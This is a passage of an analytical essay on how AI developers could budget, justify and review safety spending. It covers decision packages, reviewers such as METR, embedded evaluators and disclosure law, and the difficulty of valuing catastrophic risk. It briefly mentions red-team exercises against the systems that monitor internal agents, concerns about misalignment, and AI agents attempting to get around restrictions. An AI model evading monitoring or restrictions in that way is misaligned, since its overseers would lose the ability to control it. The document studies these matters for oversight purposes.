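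The default matters most for whatever nobody has time to review. Suppose an agency has 500 rules and enough staff to review only 300 before the deadline. The other 200 expire without anyone deciding that they should. A developer whose director has a week to read 40 safety packages could lose a safeguard in the same way.

### Making whoever cuts give the reasons

A developer could reverse the burden. Each safety activity would continue unless someone who wanted to cut it showed that the cut was acceptable.

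Chemical companies already have a procedure that could do this. Under "management of change", a company reviews how a change might affect safety before making it. US workplace-safety regulations require such a review for changes to chemicals, equipment and procedures, but not for changes to budgets or staffing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the Texas City disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its changes in personnel, policy and organisation. It also cited a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical companies covered organisational changes in their reviews. As of March 2025, the workplace-safety regulator still did not require reviews of budget cuts, according to the news site BTW Media.

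If the director of the invented portfolio wanted to cut interpretability from $25 million to $5 million, the request might have to answer these questions:

- Which work will stop, and which risks does that work address?
- What evidence suggests that the developer can do without it?
- Which other safeguards does this assume will stay?
- What would make the developer restore the money, and how long would that take?
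- Who accepts the added risk?

The question about other safeguards would help prevent the mistake in the earlier example, where a director cut three layers of protection because each looked dispensable on its own.

Omissions are harder to handle. A developer that has never tested whether its models can help with biological weapons has no test to cut, so nobody would have to explain its absence. The rule would need a list of expected activities, perhaps taken from the developer's published safety commitments, and the developer would have to give a written reason for each one it leaves out. But a developer that wrote its own list could leave off whatever it did not want to fund.

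The developer would also have to define what counts as a cut. As with OpenAI's pledge, a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share as the company grows, even if nobody proposes a cut. Someone would have to justify that decline only if the rule protected the share rather than the amount.

The main drawback of reversing the burden of proof is that existing spending again continues by default. Anyone who wants to replace an old safeguard with a better one has to prove both that the new one is worth funding and that the developer can do without the old one. Proving that a safeguard does nothing may be as hard as proving that it works. In the example of the two $4 million safeguards, the developer might spend years funding the one with a 20% chance of working because nobody could prove it useless. Managers might also hesitate to start experimental safety work if they knew it would be hard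 to stop.

The reviews could also become a formality. At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators oversaw the management-of-change system, which handled between 1,500 and 2,000 changes a year, or up to two per coordinator every working day, on top of their other duties. A developer could exempt small cuts to limit the number of reviews, but a manager could then divide a large cut into small ones. Adding up all the cuts to an activity over a year would make that harder.

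A time limit would reduce the entrenchment. The developer could review each safety activity every year or two and at first treat weak evidence as a reason to pay for a better test. If the activity's manager received money for that test and still had no stronger evidence by the next review, the burden of proof would shift to the manager. Long-term research would need a later deadline than a classifier that testers can attack next week. The developer could also promise to keep money from justified cuts in the safety budget, so that a manager who admitted that a test had become useless could spend the savings on a better one.

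## Who reviews the justification

Someone has to review the justification, whether the burden of proof falls on the manager who wants money or on the director who wants to cut it. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct, another can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may then face consequences. By that standard, the packages that Georgia's governor had no time to read did little for accountability.

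The package for the $10 million biology test could go to at least five kinds of reviewer:

| Reviewer | What they know | What they want | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chief | What everything else in the company costs, but little about biology | Spending that stays within the plan | Cut the request |
| Board | Mostly what executives tell them | A company that lasts and, at some developers, serves a public mission | Overrule or replace the chief executive |
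| Outside evaluator | How such tests go wrong, plus whatever the company shows them | An accurate report, and continued access | Publish criticism, within the limits of a contract |
| Regulator | What the law makes companies submit | Compliance and public safety | Demand answers and impose fines |
| The public | What other people publish | Protection from harm, and useful products | Complain, vote or buy from someone else |

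The finance chief has the most direct control over the money and the least reason to count harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, the test was worth $9 million more than it cost, because delaying a dangerous model would avoid $2 billion of harm. Suppose the company itself would bear only a tenth of that harm, or $200 million. A correct alarm then saves the company $200 million and costs it $200 million in delay, so it gains nothing. It still pays for the test and for the false alarms. In millions of dollars:

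- Value to the company: 0 − 9.8 − 10 = −19.8
- Value to everyone else: 0.02 × 0.80 × 1,800 = 28.8
- Value to both together: 9.0

The choice of reviewer can determine whether this test is funded before anyone argues about the evidence. A finance chief who rejects the request is doing the job properly, but a regulator with the same figures should want the test to go ahead.

### Why both sides shade the figures

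The safety team knows more about its work than anyone who reviews it, and it gains money by overstating what the work achieves. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen described a similar problem in government, where bureau heads want larger budgets and know more about their costs than the legislators who fund them. Safety researchers may exaggerate for better reasons, such as fear of disaster, but their figures would be just as hard to use.

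Reviewers who expect exaggeration can encourage more of it. Suppose a director has learned that managers overstate value by about half, and therefore divides every figure by 1.5. One manager honestly reports that a $10 million test is worth $12 million. The director marks this down to $8 million, which is less than the test costs, and rejects it. Another manager claims $18 million for an identical test, which the director marks down to $12 million and funds. The honest manager then has a reason to exaggerate next year.

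Executives have the opposite temptation, to accept a cheap minimum. An executive who chose the biology test's $1 million minimum, which includes no laboratory work, could truthfully tell the board that the company tests whether its models can help with biological weapons. A manager who expects this might protect the laboratory trials by declaring that nothing below $4.8 million is worth running. The reviewer then can't tell whether the work requires that much or the manager set the minimum high out of distrust.

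A reviewer can test some safeguards directly instead of relying on either side. METR's *Updates* describes two such exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. In the other, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A few weeks of work by one or two people costs little compared with the $15 million the invented developer spends on monitoring, and the result doesn't depend on the monitoring manager's opinion of the monitors.

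A reviewer can find much less to challenge in a budget request for interpretability research. The reviewer would probably have to ask another specialist whether the research is promising, and in a small field that specialist may well be a friend or rival of the person asking for money.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing to decision packages that a developer now gives outsiders to review. Since February 2026, the company's safety policy has included published plans for its safety work and reports that make a case for how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. It bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims and includes a review of that argument by Claude, which is Anthropic's own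 model and so not an independent reviewer.

METR had reviewed an earlier pilot report in 2025, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. One of its later reviews shows that a good conclusion can rest on a poor justification. METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February report said about automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on the basis of the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

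Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similarly split verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent a disaster. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

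The reasoning supports a larger safety budget, though a finance chief who read only the conclusion could use it to argue for a smaller one. If limited capabilities are keeping the risk low, each more capable model removes some of that protection, and the developer has to rely more on safeguards.

METR described its October review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its next review, in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

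More access for METR did not mean the public saw more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe where important evidence was missing, but readers have to rely on METR's account of much of the evidence.

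### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in its offices. Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

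OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the details for all four.

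| Evaluator | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | Their conclusions, with some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Their findings, with confidential material redacted |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, over four months | Two reports, with confidential material redacted |
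| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety case documents, over six weeks | Findings about released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons from work meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these announcements lists safety budgets among the things an evaluator may see. OpenAI says the access ranges from source code to conversations with engineers, but doesn't mention money. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether METR can see its safety budget. "Employee-like access" may not include it, because employees often cannot see what other teams spend. Anthropic plans to let evaluators monitor its compute figures, so METR may learn how many chips the safety teams used, but not how many they requested.

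An evaluator would have to talk to staff to learn about requests that executives rejected or that nobody bothered to write. OpenAI's terms make this difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, and that employees are the people who "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

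Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose this rule had applied in 2023, and a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team had told Apollo that the team was not getting its promised chips. Apollo could not have published the complaint on the researcher's word alone. With a log of chip use, it could have established the fact independently. If OpenAI had refused to confirm the complaint, Apollo could at least have reported the refusal.

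Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to give up the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

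METR's reviews count against the first charge, since METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both May and October. They don't rule out a subtler bias, because nobody knows what a reviewer without such ties would have written. The charge about authority is harder to answer. METR can question and judge, as Bovens's definition requires, but it can't make Anthropic hire another person to watch the monitors. Any consequences depend on whether Anthropic, its customers or a government responds to the reviews.

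### What the law requires

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management at AI companies was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule about safety budgets. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to giving the people responsible for managing the most serious risks "appropriate" resources, including staff, money, information and compute. Each signatory's management body has to oversee the allocation.

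The code doesn't say how much is appropriate or require developers to publish the amounts. If a regulator asked how a developer had decided, its board could use a set of decision packages to show the funding levels it considered, what each would have bought, and why it chose one of them. Without such a record, a developer could offer a total and an assurance that it was enough.

The safety frameworks published under California's SB 53 must cover the internal governance that puts them into practice. The law does not require developers to disclose what they spend on safety, and New York's RAISE Act does not appear to either. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that volunteers a safety spending figure may therefore have to defend it, which makes the figure more credible but gives the company a reason not to disclose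 it. Bills on frontier AI in the US Congress were still proposals in early December 2026.

### What a yearly budget review would add

Risk reports and embedded evaluations mostly cover how dangerous a developer's models are and how well its safeguards work. A budget reviewer would ask what the developer could change with more money and what it would lose with less. For example, Anthropic's August report describes catastrophic harm from a hidden, pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The reviewer would ask how much it would cost to make mitigation likely, rather than somewhat likely. The answer might be $5 million for better monitoring, or that nobody knows how to do it at any price, in which case the money should go to research.

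A budget review would also show what happened to earlier criticism. In May, METR recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff and offer more finely graded answer choices, which would take a little time and money. METR also recommended reporting other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress, which could cost far more. If next year's packages had to include each recommendation, either as a funded item or as a refusal with a reason, outsiders would not have to infer from the next report whether anyone had acted on it.

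The spending in a package is easier to check than most claims about risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" AI companies too early. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. But a reviewer can use payroll and chip logs to check whether a team got the 12 people and the compute its package promised. Judging whether 12 people were enough depends on the same immature science, so a budget review would be much better at detecting broken promises than inadequate ones.

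No single reviewer in the table above has the knowledge, motive and power to review the justification well, but a developer could combine two of them. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The same committee could receive the company's safety packages, with a note from an embedded evaluator on which claims looked overstated and which minimum levels looked too low to be useful. The evaluator would supply the expertise, and the board could order the company to restore funding.

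This would work only if the directors were willing to overrule the executives they depend on for most of their other information. It would also help if the evaluator did not need the executives' approval to return the following year. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work inside the company and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so a refusal would at least be visible.

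### What it would cost

How much of researchers' time the review takes depends on how well the developer controls the paperwork. Suppose the invented developer splits its $105 million of safety work into 40 packages, and each takes a senior researcher 40 hours, including the time to answer questions. The total is 1,600 hours, or about nine tenths of one person's working year. At $1 million per person per year, the review costs about $0.9 million, less than 1% of the budget. But packages can exceed their length limit, as they did at the federal agency where they ran to ten times the official length. If the hours also grew tenfold, the review would cost about $9 million, nearly as much as the biology test.

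The work would do more damage if the packages were due just before a major release. A developer could avoid some of that damage by reusing evidence from its risk reports and, if its schedule allows, setting the deadline for a quieter month.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A good safeguard package would state how many attacks get through when testers switch off each layer, which would be useful to an attacker. A request for compute could reveal the size and date of the next training run to competitors. Anthropic already treats information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and it redacted most of METR's best evidence for a similar reason. The public version of a budget review would therefore have to contain much less than the board's version. It could list each activity with its funding, name the requests that executives refused, and include the evaluator's statement on whether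 the summary was fair. Even the list of refusals might reveal where the defences are weak, so the developer might publish part of it a year late.

The packages would also create legal evidence. A manager would have to write down what could happen without the money. If an executive refused the request and that harm occurred, the victims' lawyers would ask for the document. This prospect should make executives more careful about refusing. It could also lead company lawyers to edit the packages until the consequence of not funding each activity was too vague to embarrass anyone or help the board decide. An evaluator who could interview the manager directly would be more likely to learn what the first draft said.

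## When the cost of a catastrophe cannot be stated

Even without lawyers reading the drafts, a manager would struggle to write down what could happen if a safeguard against catastrophe lost its funding. The natural figure to give is how much the safeguard reduces expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The manager of the biology test could at least calculate this, because the example supplied a harm of $2 billion and a probability, though a debatable one.

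Expected-loss calculations break down for catastrophes, which are very unlikely and very costly, because of four problems that would each have to be solved separately. Experts disagree enormously about the probability of a catastrophe. A few extreme outcomes can dominate the average loss. The developer would bear only part of the loss. A year without a disaster is almost no evidence of whether a safeguard works.

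### A probability that nobody can settle

Suppose an activity costs $50 million a year and removes 1% of the yearly risk of a catastrophe. It is then worth 0.01 × probability × loss. Three reviewers might fill in the formula like this:

| Reviewer | Yearly probability | Loss | Value of the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $100,000 |
| In between | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $100 million |
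| Alarmed | 1 in 100 | $1,000 trillion | $100 billion |

The alarmed reviewer's figure is a million times the sceptic's. The sceptic values the activity at one five-hundredth of its cost, and the alarmed reviewer values it at 2,000 times its cost. Smaller disagreements can also change the decision. If the reviewer in between lowered the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500, the value would fall to $40 million and the request would fail. As with the biology test, nobody could show that either probability was wrong.

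Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts answered over three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing each other's reasons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%.

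Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since one tournament counted only disasters that killed 800 million people or more. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain if both groups had answered the same question. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

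A developer could not just add these estimates together, because eighteen risks at 10% each come to 180%, and a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all had the same underlying cause, it could be as low as 10%. The experts did not estimate this combined chance, so a director with 18 packages, each justified as reducing a different 10% risk, could count the same catastrophe many times.

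### Averages that depend on the worst case

Even if people agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, they would still have to estimate how bad it would be. The average over a few hundred cases is a good guide for many kinds of loss, such as the cost of a house fire, but a poor one when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger.

The Pareto distribution is the standard example. If *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is an exponent that sets how quickly the tail thins out, then:

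- chance that a loss exceeds *x* = (*m* / *x*)^*a*
- average loss = *m* × *a* / (*a* − 1), if *a* is above 1

A small exponent means a heavy tail, and the average becomes very sensitive to it as it approaches 1:

| Exponent | Average loss, as a multiple of the smallest | Share of the average that comes from the worst 1% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% |
| 1.05 | 21 | 80% |
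| 1 or less | Infinite | No finite average |

If losses follow a power law with a minimum of $1 billion and a tail exponent of 1.1, half of them are below $1.9 billion, but the average is $11 billion, and only about 7% of losses exceed that average. Lowering the exponent to 1.05 nearly doubles the average. A handful of disasters is too little data to distinguish 1.1 from 1.05, so the manager's figure would depend on an exponent that the evidence cannot determine.

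No real loss is infinite, because there is only so much to lose. But if losses are capped, the average depends heavily on the cap. With an exponent of 0.5 and a smallest loss of $1 billion, the average is about $62 billion if losses are capped at $1 trillion and about $2 trillion if they are capped at $1,000 trillion.

The economist Martin Weitzman found a more general version of this problem while studying climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people would give up today to be sure of one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The argument has four steps:

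1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. With future consumption *C* measured against today's, its value is *C*^(−*η*), where *η* measures how much people dislike risk. At *η* = 2, losing half of all consumption makes the next unit worth four times as much, and losing 99% makes it worth 10,000 times as much.
2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes are spread, so people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
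3. Even if growth follows an ordinary bell curve, allowing for every spread that the curve might have produces a new curve with a heavy tail.
4. Towards the worst outcomes, the value of an extra unit then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average has no limit.

Weitzman also tried capping the loss by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor. The floor depends on the value people place on avoiding the end of civilisation, estimated by analogy with what they pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth 100 times as much as at the 1% floor. The "dismal theorem" is that the answer grows without limit as this value rises, however many observations people have. Weitzman concludes that an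 analyst can easily remove the infinity, but the large number that remains depends on a cap nobody understands.

William Nordhaus, who did much to found the economics of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and so applies to few real cases. He developed the objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that people would pay almost anything to avoid zero consumption. This implies they would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10 to the power of a million, but real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous.

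The tail also has to be heavy enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem holds only if *η* exceeds one plus the Pareto exponent for collapses in consumption. Nordhaus estimated that exponent from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lower exponent, the theorem would need an *η* above about 3.4, and economists often use about 2. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet shown that the theorem applies.

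The country data are weak evidence about AI. A country whose economy collapsed between 1950 and 2007 could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them, and the data include no catastrophe that struck every country at once. Nordhaus does not claim otherwise, and he lists "robotic enslavement" with asteroids among the possibilities that require careful attention to the tail of the distribution.

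In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied to the first version of the objection. Nordhaus had questioned the formula for how people value consumption, but used the same formula in his own climate models. Weitzman wrote of Nordhaus that if changing the formula could overturn the results, "he is making my case for me". In that case, both economists had shown that the answer depends on assumptions about conditions nobody has experienced.

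Nordhaus's most useful point for budgeting is that the theorem doesn't model any policy. A package has to show what difference the money makes, and the worst outcomes affect that difference only if the activity can prevent them. A classifier that stops amateurs from misusing a model may do nothing about the largest disasters, so its value can be finite and quite modest even if the average loss from AI is enormous.

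Nordhaus also suggests a check that a budget reviewer could copy. Suppose officials decide how close to a fault line people may build by considering every earthquake likely to occur once in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes. The extremes control the answer if the safe distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, but not if it levels off. The reviewer could likewise raise the cap on the loss tenfold several times. If the activity's value doesn't level off, the package should state the cap next to the value, because the cap largely determines it.

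### The part of the loss that the developer escapes

A company cannot lose more than everything it has. If it causes damage beyond that, it goes bankrupt and the victims go unpaid, while limited liability generally protects the shareholders' other property. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Society would lose $1,000 trillion, but the developer could lose at most $1 trillion. The activity that removes 1% of the risk is then worth:

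- to the developer: 0.01 × 0.001 × $1 trillion = $10 million
- to society: 0.01 × 0.001 × $1,000 trillion = $10 billion

The $50 million request is worth $10 million to the developer and $10 billion to everyone combined. The finance chief who turned down the biology test faced the same kind of gap, but the company bore a tenth of the harm in that case. Here it bears a thousandth, and its share shrinks further as the catastrophe gets worse.

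The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed described a similar mismatch. They mostly rated the developers of general-purpose AI as moderately to highly vulnerable to AI risks, and rated users and the affected public as highly to extremely vulnerable, yet they gave those developers some of the highest responsibility for reducing the risks. Competition makes the mismatch worse, because a developer that slows down to invest in safety alone loses ground to its competitors, while society receives most of the benefit.

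Insurance could in principle correct some of this problem. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would charge a risky developer more, and the premium would give the budget director an outside estimate of the risk. But insurers avoid losses that they cannot price or that could hit many customers at once. Ordinary policies have long excluded war and nuclear accidents. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Insurers may still cover such harm, and specialist insurers sell policies for it.

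Those policies have payout limits, however. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and the yearly chance of a full claim is 1 in 1,000, a fair premium is about $1 million before the insurer's costs. That premium reflects only the first $1 billion of damage, which is one millionth of the loss in a $1,000 trillion catastrophe.

Governments sometimes limit liability on purpose. US law caps what the nuclear industry must pay for a single accident at roughly $16 billion, partly because companies would not build reactors if they faced the full risk. Regulators then have to require precautions that the companies would otherwise have reason to skip. An AI developer could close some of the gap between its own liability and society's loss by telling managers to use society's loss in their decision packages. But its finance chief would need clear instructions from the board to approve spending that loses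 the company money.

### A quiet year proves very little

A year without a catastrophe may mean that a safeguard worked or that it had nothing to stop, so the safeguard's manager can cite that year to defend its budget, and the director can cite it to justify a cut. Several such years add very little evidence either way.

Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 99.5% with the safeguard and 99.0% without it. A reviewer who saw five such years would learn almost nothing about whether the safeguard had halved the risk.

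Accident-free years are hardly better evidence of how large the risk is. Suppose a reviewer initially considers a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 100 equally likely to be right. After five years without an accident, the reviewer should favour the lower figure by only about 51 to 49. At the usual 95% confidence level, those five years rule out only yearly risks above about 45%. Ruling out risks above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 accident-free years.

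Even 3,000 years would help only if the risk stayed the same, and AI developers replace their models every few months. A safe year with last year's model is weak evidence about a new one that can do more. Each year, a budget director faces the wider "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

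Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a developer can learn more from them. It could count how often an AI agent tried to get around a restriction, or how often a user came close to obtaining dangerous instructions. But someone still has to judge how many near misses to expect for each disaster, and people can draw the wrong lesson from them, as NASA's managers did when space shuttles survived foam strikes before the Columbia disaster.

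### What one economist thinks the world should spend

A director who leaves out an estimate of the expected loss still implies one by deciding what to fund. For example, refusing $50 million for an activity that removes 1% of the risk makes sense only if the expected loss is below $5 billion a year. Writing that figure down lets other people dispute it, and the director may find on reflection that they don't believe it.

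Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes the most ambitious attempt to estimate the total in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when writing safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person.

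In Jones's model, people choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-off risk of extinction. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

safety spending / consumption = responsiveness × risk × value of life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value. With a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

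The full model allows for diminishing returns and for a part of the risk that no spending can remove. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best yearly spending is then 15.8% of output. Jones changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
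|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Future generations count, to a modest degree | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges, including an extinction risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

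Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US output at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones's claim seems right if the inputs are even roughly correct. The earlier estimate of Anthropic's safety compute was at most $600 million a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year, which is less than 1% of $310 billion.

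Jones's baseline avoids unlimited losses by counting only people already alive. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the alarmed reviewer's figure of $1,000 trillion was not unreasonably high. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to the far future.

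The model's weak point is how much the spending achieves, because nobody has measured what share of the risk a year's output would remove. Jones lets that share vary from nothing to 99%, so the third of runs that came out at zero reflects the ranges Jones chose and does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that safety spending is useless. The model supports a much larger total for society, but because it treats safety spending as a single sum, it cannot help a director choose between a classifier and an interpretability team.

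### Building the figure from its parts

Risk modellers try to replace one large guess with several smaller ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiplied the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does.

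In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 15 per attacker and the success rate to 6%, the total rises to $18 million. A safeguard that undid the increase would be worth $8 million a year, and a reviewer who doubted that figure could say which factor looked wrong.

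Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage that attackers do without AI from case studies and data on past attacks. For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, they then asked nine security experts how each factor would change if AI could solve increasingly difficult test problems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a similar method, in which experts individually give a best guess and a range, discuss them, and then estimate again. A computer drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

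In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage. But the estimates were fragile. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the starting figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

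Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of the four factors is twice as high as it should be, the total is 16 times too high. Even for ransomware, a crime that happens every day, the experts' results were so skewed that a few extreme cases pulled the average above the middle half of the distribution.

Good estimates are also expensive. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, few experts understand both AI development and the fields where it could do harm, and gathering their judgements takes a lot of time and money. Participants saw promise in using language models to simulate experts. When Murray and colleagues tried this, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts'. But the humans' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high, and the gap widened as the AI became more capable. A developer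 that used simulated experts to save money might get systematically low figures for its most capable models.

Cyberattacks are also relatively easy to model, because there is plenty of data on past attacks. A model of how people might lose control of an AI system would have no past cases to draw on, so the values given to its factors would be opinions. Breaking a disagreement into parts could still show where people differ.

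A manager could report the uncertainty instead of a single figure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five levels of analysis, from naming the worst case to drawing a family of curves. Each curve gives the chance of exceeding different amounts of harm, and the distance between the curves shows how uncertain the analysts are. In a package, the manager might write that the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is between 1% and 4%, and that the chance of a loss above $1 trillion is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500. A reviewer could see from the width of the second range that any average that includes it is unreliable.

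### How likely would the harm have to be?

Break-even analysis, which gave the 1.4% figure for the biology test, asks how high the probability would have to be for the activity to pay:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

For the $50 million activity that removes 1% of the risk, the answers are:

| Loss | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 20 |
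| $1 trillion | 1 in 200 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |
| $1,000 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |

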